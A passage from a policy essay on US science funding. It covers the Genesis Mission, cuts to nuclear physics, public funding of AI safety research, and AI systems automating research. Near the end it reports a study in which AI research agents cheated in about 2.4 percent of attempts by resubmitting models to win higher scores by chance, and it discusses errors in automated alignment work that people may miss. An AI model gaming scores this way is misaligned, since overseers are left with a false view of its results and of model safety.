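The $1.2 billion in the last row slightly exceeds the $1.11 billion cut, so if Congress approved everything, the department's science offices together would get slightly more than in 2026, but much more of the money would go to computers. The $1.2 billion is largely for three AI supercomputers at the Oak Ridge and Argonne laboratories. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the cuts would fall mainly on research and that fusion is the only division whose research funding would rise.

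The committee says the $1.2 billion was reallocated from the Office of Science. Zhang says it came from funds Congress had already approved for hydrogen projects under President Biden. Zhang's account is more specific, and if it is right, the money for the supercomputers would not come directly from science grants. The House bill rejected both parts of the plan by increasing the Office of Science's budget and giving the new office no money. As of November 2026, Congress had not settled the 2027 budget.

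### Nuclear physics pays part of the bill

The department had no separate appropriation for the mission in 2026, so it took money from other research. The Biophysical Society's *BPS in the Beltway* (2026) reported in April that about 10 percent of existing research budgets in the Office of Science would go to Genesis. The March competition was worth less than 4 percent of the office's budget, but much of that budget pays for building and running large facilities, so the effect on grants was bigger than that percentage suggests.

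The best-documented case is nuclear physics. Congress gave the field $866 million for 2026, its highest budget ever and 5 percent more than the year before. Yet in March the leaders of the American Physical Society's Division of Nuclear Physics wrote to Congress that the department had told researchers to expect most research budgets to be cut by a third. In their letter, *Support for research in nuclear physics*, they warned that more than a third of university groups would lose their funding. They attributed the cuts to the department's decision to put facilities first and the lack of dedicated money for Genesis.

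The letter is good evidence that the mission contributed to the cut, but not that it was the main cause. If nuclear physics lost the same 10 percent as the rest of the office, Genesis would account for about three-tenths of the one-third cut, and the facilities would account for most of the rest. The letter also describes what researchers had been told to expect, and its signatories wanted Congress to step in. By June the department was planning to spend about $210 million on nuclear physics research in 2026 and $481 million on running facilities, according to Stephenson. The president's request for 2027 would cut research by another $62 million, and the House bill would cut it by about $10 million.

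Nuclear physicists can compete for some of the lost money. Two of the mission's challenges, on particle accelerators and on unifying physics "from quarks to the cosmos", suit their skills, and department officials told researchers that they might recover funding through Genesis awards. But a group that studies nuclear theory with pencil and paper would have to propose work that uses AI. The department supplies more than 95 percent of the money for American nuclear physics research, so a group that refuses has almost nowhere else to apply. This lets the department redirect nuclear physicists without paying them extra to switch, much as the Mansfield Amendment did in the 1970s. The department's nuclear physics programme supports about 1,400 staff with doctorates and 720 graduate students, and the students have the least time to wait for funding to return.

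### Is it worth the disruption?

Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who runs the mission, argues that the country must not wait. He told Congress in December 2025 that AI already speeds up some work by a factor of 100, 1,000 or even 10,000, and that a rival that adopted it first would gain an overwhelming lead. In April 2026 he named China as that rival.

Very large gains on some tasks are compatible with modest gains overall, because a project also includes steps that AI does not speed up. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by

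1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s* ÷ *k*).

Suppose AI makes computer simulations 1,000 times faster. If simulations took a fifth of a project's time, the project finishes about 1.25 times as fast. If they took half, it finishes almost twice as fast. To double the speed of research, AI has to help with steps that take at least half the time, and in much of science the slow steps are physical experiments. This is a good reason for the department to pay for robotic laboratories as well as AI models.

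Critics of the mission mostly like the idea of using AI in science. IFP wants Congress to fund the mission, but only once the department has chosen fewer goals, noting that the Manhattan Project had one goal while Genesis had 26. In July the administration instead expanded the list to 33, ranging from childhood cancer to nuclear weapon parts. IFP also doubts that the government should compete where companies are ahead. Industry has invested more than $100 billion in AI data centres, so another federal supercomputer adds little to national computing capacity. But few companies would pay to collect data that anyone can use. On this view, the best parts of the mission may be routine work such as cleaning up old experimental records.

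Asad Ramzanali, a former chief of staff at the White House science office, welcomed the March competition but contrasted it with the president's request to cut the National Science Foundation by 55 percent, according to *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026). He argued that future advances in AI may come from biologists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists whom the foundation supports. The Energy Department's chief of staff, Carl Coe, said in April that the mission needed "a lot more" funding but could not say how much, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* (2026).

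### Partner companies and training

Companies and other outside partners have promised the mission more than $800 million, over twice the value of the July awards. The Department of Energy (2026) says this support includes computing time, credits, access to AI models, expertise and some direct funding, and comes from a consortium that includes 41 industry, nonprofit and philanthropic organisations. Google's share is $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have also signed agreements with the department.

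This looks like crowding in, but the $800 million is not the same as $800 million of extra private research. Cloud credits probably cost the provider less than their stated value, and they introduce scientists to a product their laboratories may later pay for. The partners also gain access to the department's data and expertise.

The training plans so far exceed their funding. The executive order called for fellowships, internships and apprenticeships, with places at the national laboratories, if Congress provided the funds. Gil wants to train tens of thousands of scientists and engineers to use AI, and has proposed a new version of the 1958 National Defense Education Act. Most people trained under such a plan would be existing researchers, who can learn to use AI in months, but Gil also wants more students who know both computing and a physical science, which takes years of study.

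The National Science Foundation awarded 2,599 graduate fellowships in 2026, up from 1,500 the year before but only slightly above the previous record of 2,554 in 2023. The last 500 awarded went disproportionately to students in fields such as AI and quantum information science. The fellowships are portable, as Romer recommended, but the foundation can still influence what students study by choosing whom to fund.

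### Funding people instead of institutions

The day before the July announcement, Kratsios published a report, *Science: A New Golden Age*, meant to update Vannevar Bush's 1945 report. He argues that federal funding has come to serve established institutions more than individual scientists. The White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026) summarises his proposals, which include new kinds of research organisation, less reliance on "slow consensus peer review", and units that study how well funding methods work. Kratsios also wants smaller overhead payments to universities and "golden tickets", which let a single reviewer rescue an unusual proposal that a panel would reject.

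Golden tickets could help an unfashionable idea survive, as can having several independent funders. But the report is in some tension with Genesis, which it also wants the government to fully fund and expand. The mission's large awards require partnerships between laboratories, companies and universities or other nonprofits, and its rules limit how many proposals each institution can lead. A scientist with a good idea but no industrial partner may find it harder to apply than before. Democrats in Congress said the talk of a golden age masked damage to American science, according to NPR's *Trump officials herald a golden age of science* (2026).

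Agencies with research budgets of at least $3 billion had until about mid-October to submit plans for carrying out the administration's priorities, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. On 8 October the White House held a summit and announced what it called the most ambitious set of science initiatives this century. They cover AI, quantum computing, nuclear-powered space exploration and biomedicine, and IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026) values them at more than $6 billion. That sum combines federal money with contributions from companies, universities and philanthropies, so it does not measure new public spending. Adding it to July's $5 billion could also count some money twice.

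### What could be measured, and when

Several of the mission's promises have dates:

| Date | What could be measured |
|---|---|
| August 2026 | Whether the platform works for at least one challenge |
| November 2026 | Use of the platform, student participation, publications and partnerships, in the first annual report to the president |
| Early 2027 | How many of the nine-month projects pass a test of progress at six months |
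| 2028 | Whether the department has an error-corrected quantum computer useful for science |
| About 2029 | Results of the first three-year projects |
| About 2035 | Whether scientific productivity has doubled |

The order does not require the department to publish its annual report. The most useful early evidence may come from the six-month tests, because each small team has to estimate numerically how much AI improves its research. Some challenges also have clear targets, such as building nuclear plants twice as fast and cutting their operating costs by more than half.

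Whether productivity has doubled will be much harder to judge. When a congressman asked how to assess the mission, Gil suggested looking at computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, how well the AI models solve problems, and whether scientists use them. These measures would show that the department had built the tools and that scientists used them, but not that science had become more productive. A crude measure of output per dollar could mislead. If the government cut research spending by 13 percent and discoveries continued at the old rate for a few years because of earlier work, productivity would appear to rise by 15 percent with no help from AI.

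There is no evidence yet that Genesis has caused scientists to change fields, enter research or leave it. The March competition drew the largest response in the department's history, so economists could compare teams that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost, and follow their members through university payrolls as Tham and colleagues did. But that comparison would miss part of the effect, because the losing teams had also turned towards AI to apply. Economists could better test redirection by comparing research areas that lost a large share of their ordinary grants to the mission with similar areas that lost little, and tracking where their students and postdocs were working two or three years later.

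## Public money for AI safety research when companies pay more

The Energy Department can push nuclear physicists towards AI because those physicists have almost no other funder, whereas AI researchers have many. Private investors put $285.88 billion into American AI in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a university institute's annual survey of the field. That is more than fifty times the $5 billion that the administration attached to several years of the Genesis Mission. The comparison exaggerates the gap in research funding, since investors' money also pays for data centres and sales staff. But companies do lead the field, producing over 90 percent of notable AI models, according to the same report.

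AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of their work concerns alignment, which means getting a system to do what its developers intend. Companies fund some of this work because customers want products that behave as expected. They have less reason to fund research that rivals can use for free, or tests that might show a profitable product to be dangerous. A government that wants more of this research has to compete with companies for the same researchers.

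### Where AI researchers work

Stanford HAI publishes survey figures on the first jobs of people with new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada:

| First job | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 280 | 288 |
| Academia | 79 | 145 |
| Government | 3 | 9 |

Industry's share of new graduates fell from 77 to 65 percent, and universities took 66 of the 80 extra graduates. This counts against the common claim that companies are drawing researchers out of universities, at least for new graduates. The survey records only first jobs, so it would miss people who joined companies later. It also defines AI narrowly. Under a broader definition that includes applied mathematics, American universities awarded about 6,000 AI-related software doctorates in 2024, 55 percent of them to people who were not US residents. Under either definition, very few new doctoral graduates go straight into government.

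The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026) provides the best recent evidence on established researchers. It sampled more than 10,000 authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Between 2022 and 2025, the share working in the United States fell from 46 to 34 percent, while the share working in China rose from 27 to 41 percent. The United States still gained more researchers from abroad than it lost. Some of its decline may reflect secrecy, because a company that stops publishing drops out of the sample even if nobody leaves. Google was the top institution in 2022, but Peking University had replaced it by 2025.

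Fewer Americans are now training for these jobs. Enrolment in computer science at four-year universities fell by 11 percent between 2024 and 2025. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell again in autumn 2026, by more than 12 percent, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures reported by Business Standard that October. Over two years, those programmes lost 18 percent of their undergraduates and 27 percent of their graduate students.

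In the cobweb model, students respond to current pay and jobs. Here they seem to be responding to the shortage of entry-level programming work, although pay for leading AI researchers has never been higher. Entry-level programmers and AI researchers compete for different jobs, but universities draw most of their future AI researchers from computer science undergraduates. If computer science enrollment keeps falling, there could be fewer new doctorates in the early 2030s.

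### The difference in pay

In 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, commonly advertised more ordinary research posts at over $300,000 a year, not counting shares. A new assistant professor of computer science in the United States earns somewhat more than $100,000 for a nine-month year. The top of the main US federal pay scale is just under $200,000, and the UK's AI Security Institute was advertising research posts at up to £145,000.

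A public laboratory therefore offers perhaps half of what a company does, or much less for the most sought-after people. Some still take the job, including Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, who previously led safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Stern's finding that scientists will give up pay for freedom to publish helps explain such moves, and a government job also offers influence over policy and access to several companies' models. But a few senior hires don't indicate how many other people turned the institute down.

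Companies also compete for the people who check their work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. One member of its team had been discussing a job there and declined an offer, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work.

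### What public funders buy

Britain has the largest public programme. Its AI Security Institute opened in 2023 with £100 million and by 2025 had more than 100 technical staff, who test companies' models and do their own research. It also funds research outside the institute through the Alignment Project. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported the launch in July 2025, a week after the White House called for similar funding. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

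The main public programmes are small by the standards of the field:

| Programme | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| UK Alignment Project, first round | £27 million | 60 projects in eight countries |
| UK systemic safety grants | about £4 million | 20 projects on AI in services such as healthcare and energy |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59 million | Mathematical guarantees that an AI system will stay within set limits |
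| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | Government and university research |
| US National Science Foundation, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million from 2023, partly philanthropic | University projects |
| EU AI Office | about €9 million, offered in 2025 | Outside help in assessing risks from advanced models |

The figure for the systemic grants comes from *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026). ARIA is a British research agency modelled partly on DARPA. Its programme funds mathematicians and computer scientists to develop precise models of settings such as an electricity grid, and software that can prove a proposed action is safe within the model. The guarantee is only as reliable as the model, so much of the research is about how to describe the world accurately enough.

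Philanthropists spend on a similar scale. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a foundation, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals, slightly more than the first round of the Alignment Project.

### Did the grants bring in new people?

The Alignment Project tried to attract outsiders. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and winning projects in mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Only about one application in thirteen succeeded, which suggests that many more researchers were interested than the fund had money to support.

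This is weak evidence that people changed what they work on. An economist who already studies contracts for untrustworthy agents can call the same work alignment, and some winners were already specialists. No one appears to have published a study of what the applicants worked on before and afterwards.

The fund's grants average £450,000 in total and, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, typically run from £50,000 to £1 million. Myers found that moving a biomedical scientist by one standard deviation took about an extra $1 million a year. At that price, the fund could persuade few people to make even a short move. But moving a mathematician should cost less, because there is no laboratory to re-equip. The one expensive thing alignment research does need is computing, and DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the fund offers up to £5 million in cloud computing credits.

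Goolsbee's argument about wages applies when the government is a large part of the market. A small public buyer has an advantage here, because £27 million is far too little to raise the pay of AI researchers in general. But new funders could still bid against one another for the much smaller group who already specialise in safety.

### Proposals for a Manhattan Project

Some people want the government to become a large buyer instead. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" its first recommendation. The programme would race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission defined as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. Congress would let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Defense Department would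 give the project its highest priority rating, so suppliers would have to fill the project's orders before others.

The commission gave no budget, but even government spending on the scale of Apollo would be less than private investors put into American AI in 2025. NASA's spending peaked at about 0.7 percent of national income in 1966, and the same share today would be roughly $220 billion a year.

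Other proposals have different aims, and several take CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as their model:

| Proposal | Goal | Money | Computing power | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China commission, November 2024 | Reach AGI first | Not stated | Not stated | Companies under contract |
| Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, January 2025 | A European laboratory for trustworthy advanced AI | Over €30 billion in the first three years | Enough to compete with leading companies | In-house teams and outside grantees |
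| European Commission, February 2025 | Shared computers for training large models | €20 billion fund | About 100,000 advanced chips at each site | The users' own employees |
| Epoch AI, a research group, June 2025 (an estimate, not a recommendation) | The largest possible training run | Similar to Apollo's peak share of the economy | About 10,000 times what GPT-4 needed, by the end of 2027 | Not considered |

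The European Commission's plan would mainly buy computing hardware, although the Commission called it "akin to a CERN for AI". CERN hires its own staff and gives thousands of visiting physicists a common research programme, while the European plan would let users work on their own projects. The think tank's version is closer to a joint laboratory. A stricter 2023 proposal by the policy researchers Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis would make an international laboratory the only place allowed to develop the most advanced AI.

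### Objections and replies

The American plan would probably not move many researchers, because the people an AGI project would want are already building advanced AI at the companies that would receive the contracts. In 1940, the people the government wanted were in physics departments, working on something else. Much of the plan's money would pay for work that investors are funding anyway. Supporters can reasonably answer that the main benefits would be speed and security, because a priority rating would bring chips and power equipment sooner and a government programme could guard its models better. But the case then depends on whether the country needs AGI sooner, since the companies are already working towards it without government help.

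Secrecy would make staffing harder because a classified project needs people with security clearances, and more than half of the people earning AI-related software doctorates in the United States are not residents. The Carnegie Endowment also found that researchers with first degrees from China make up a growing share of those working in America. The refugee physicists on the Manhattan Project could hardly go home, but an AI researcher who is denied clearance can take a good job in Beijing or London.

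Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would notice data centres of that size and might sabotage the project or start one of its own. Defenders of the idea reply that companies in both countries are already racing, and that governments could negotiate limits more easily if they controlled the work. Nobody has tested either prediction, but a project openly intended to win would be an awkward starting point for negotiations. The concern about how rivals would react applies much less to an international laboratory.

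The goal is also vague, since experts disagree about what would count as AGI, whereas the wartime scientists could tell whether a bomb had exploded. The government was the only customer for the bomb, but AI has a huge number of private customers, whose payments already reward most kinds of progress. Safety research looks more suitable for public money because fewer customers pay for it directly. But it has no single endpoint either, so OSRD's varied portfolio would be a better model for it than the Manhattan Project.

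A joint laboratory also raises practical doubts. Member countries tend to want contracts in proportion to what they pay in, and chips become outdated quickly while governments negotiate. If the laboratory published everything, as CERN does, it could help the companies it was meant to keep up with. Restricting it to safety research would only reduce that problem, because a method that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful. Getting enough computing power may be less difficult. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Their share is growing, so a government that waits will have less computing power available to it.

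### If AI does the research

All these plans assume that skilled people are the scarce resource. If AI systems do more of the research, a public programme might need fewer people and more computing power.

The strongest evidence that this is happening comes from METR's visit to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that METR concluded the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure, a combined score on many benchmarks, was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

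Outsiders can't check much of this. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The acceleration is fairly well supported, but the 80 percent figure is a judgement that readers have to take on trust.

Karthik Tadepalli disputes the 80 percent. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models. Companies also use computing power to test ideas, and a company whose researchers speed up has good reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

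research progress = labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45.

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain (measured in logarithms). Taking 55 percent of METR's 80 percent gives 44 percent for AI's contribution to labour, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that the share is below half.

The same formula can test whether people matter less. Here labour means everything that people and AI systems contribute together. Suppose a laboratory doubles its human staff:

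| Role of AI | Gain from doubling the staff |
|---|---|
| No AI | 46% |
| AI makes each person ten times as fast | 46% |
| AI does nine-tenths of the work on its own | 5% |

Doubling research computing power gives a 37 percent gain in every row, though the gain in the last row could be larger because the laboratory could also run more AI workers. With a tool that speeds people up, each additional person still adds the same percentage gain as before, so the shortage of researchers eases only when AI can replace them.

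Anthropic seems to be mostly in the middle row. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates very roughly that doubling the pace of progress would take a tenfold speed-up in researchers' work, which Cotra compares to living ten days for every day outside. Cotra works at METR but did not work on its assessment, which found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Anthropic may be approaching the last row, though. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports the company's own figure from September.

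AI agents can already do some safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in small open models, such as deception, flattery and revealing private information. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and shared the results. Their methods reduced all ten faults, including on tests the agents had never seen.

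For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not help.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150, so luck raised its score somewhat. Even so, an agent cost only about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents running for the full 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours, although the agents' figure excludes the chips used for the experiments. At these rates, the Alignment Project's first round would pay for about 120 researchers for a year or nine million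 hours of agents.

These results apply to faults that someone can already measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much important alignment work is too vague for a benchmark and hard for people to supervise. Automated research on it could contain errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, leaving everyone wrongly confident that a new model is safe, even if the AI systems doing the research were not trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

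Cheap AI agents therefore make some people more valuable, above all those who can design a good test or recognise a convincing mistake. Training such people may be getting harder. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, found AI-generated text in 29 percent of American science and engineering dissertations filed in 2026. They worry that students are skipping some of the work that would have made them experts. Graduates with AI text in their dissertations were less likely to go into academic research than others from the same programme and year, though this may be because students already bound for industry care less about the writing.

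Computing power will not be enough for a public programme either. In their last experiment, Chen and colleagues had one Claude model correct an early, unreleased version of a stronger one. After about 60 hours, the corrected model scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. A public laboratory could have paid for the agents, but it would have needed Anthropic to supply the unreleased model.

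Governments also can't see how much companies already spend on safety, so they can't judge whether public money adds anything. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a self-reported snapshot of how the company divides its computing power. METR had planned to check the split between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway through.
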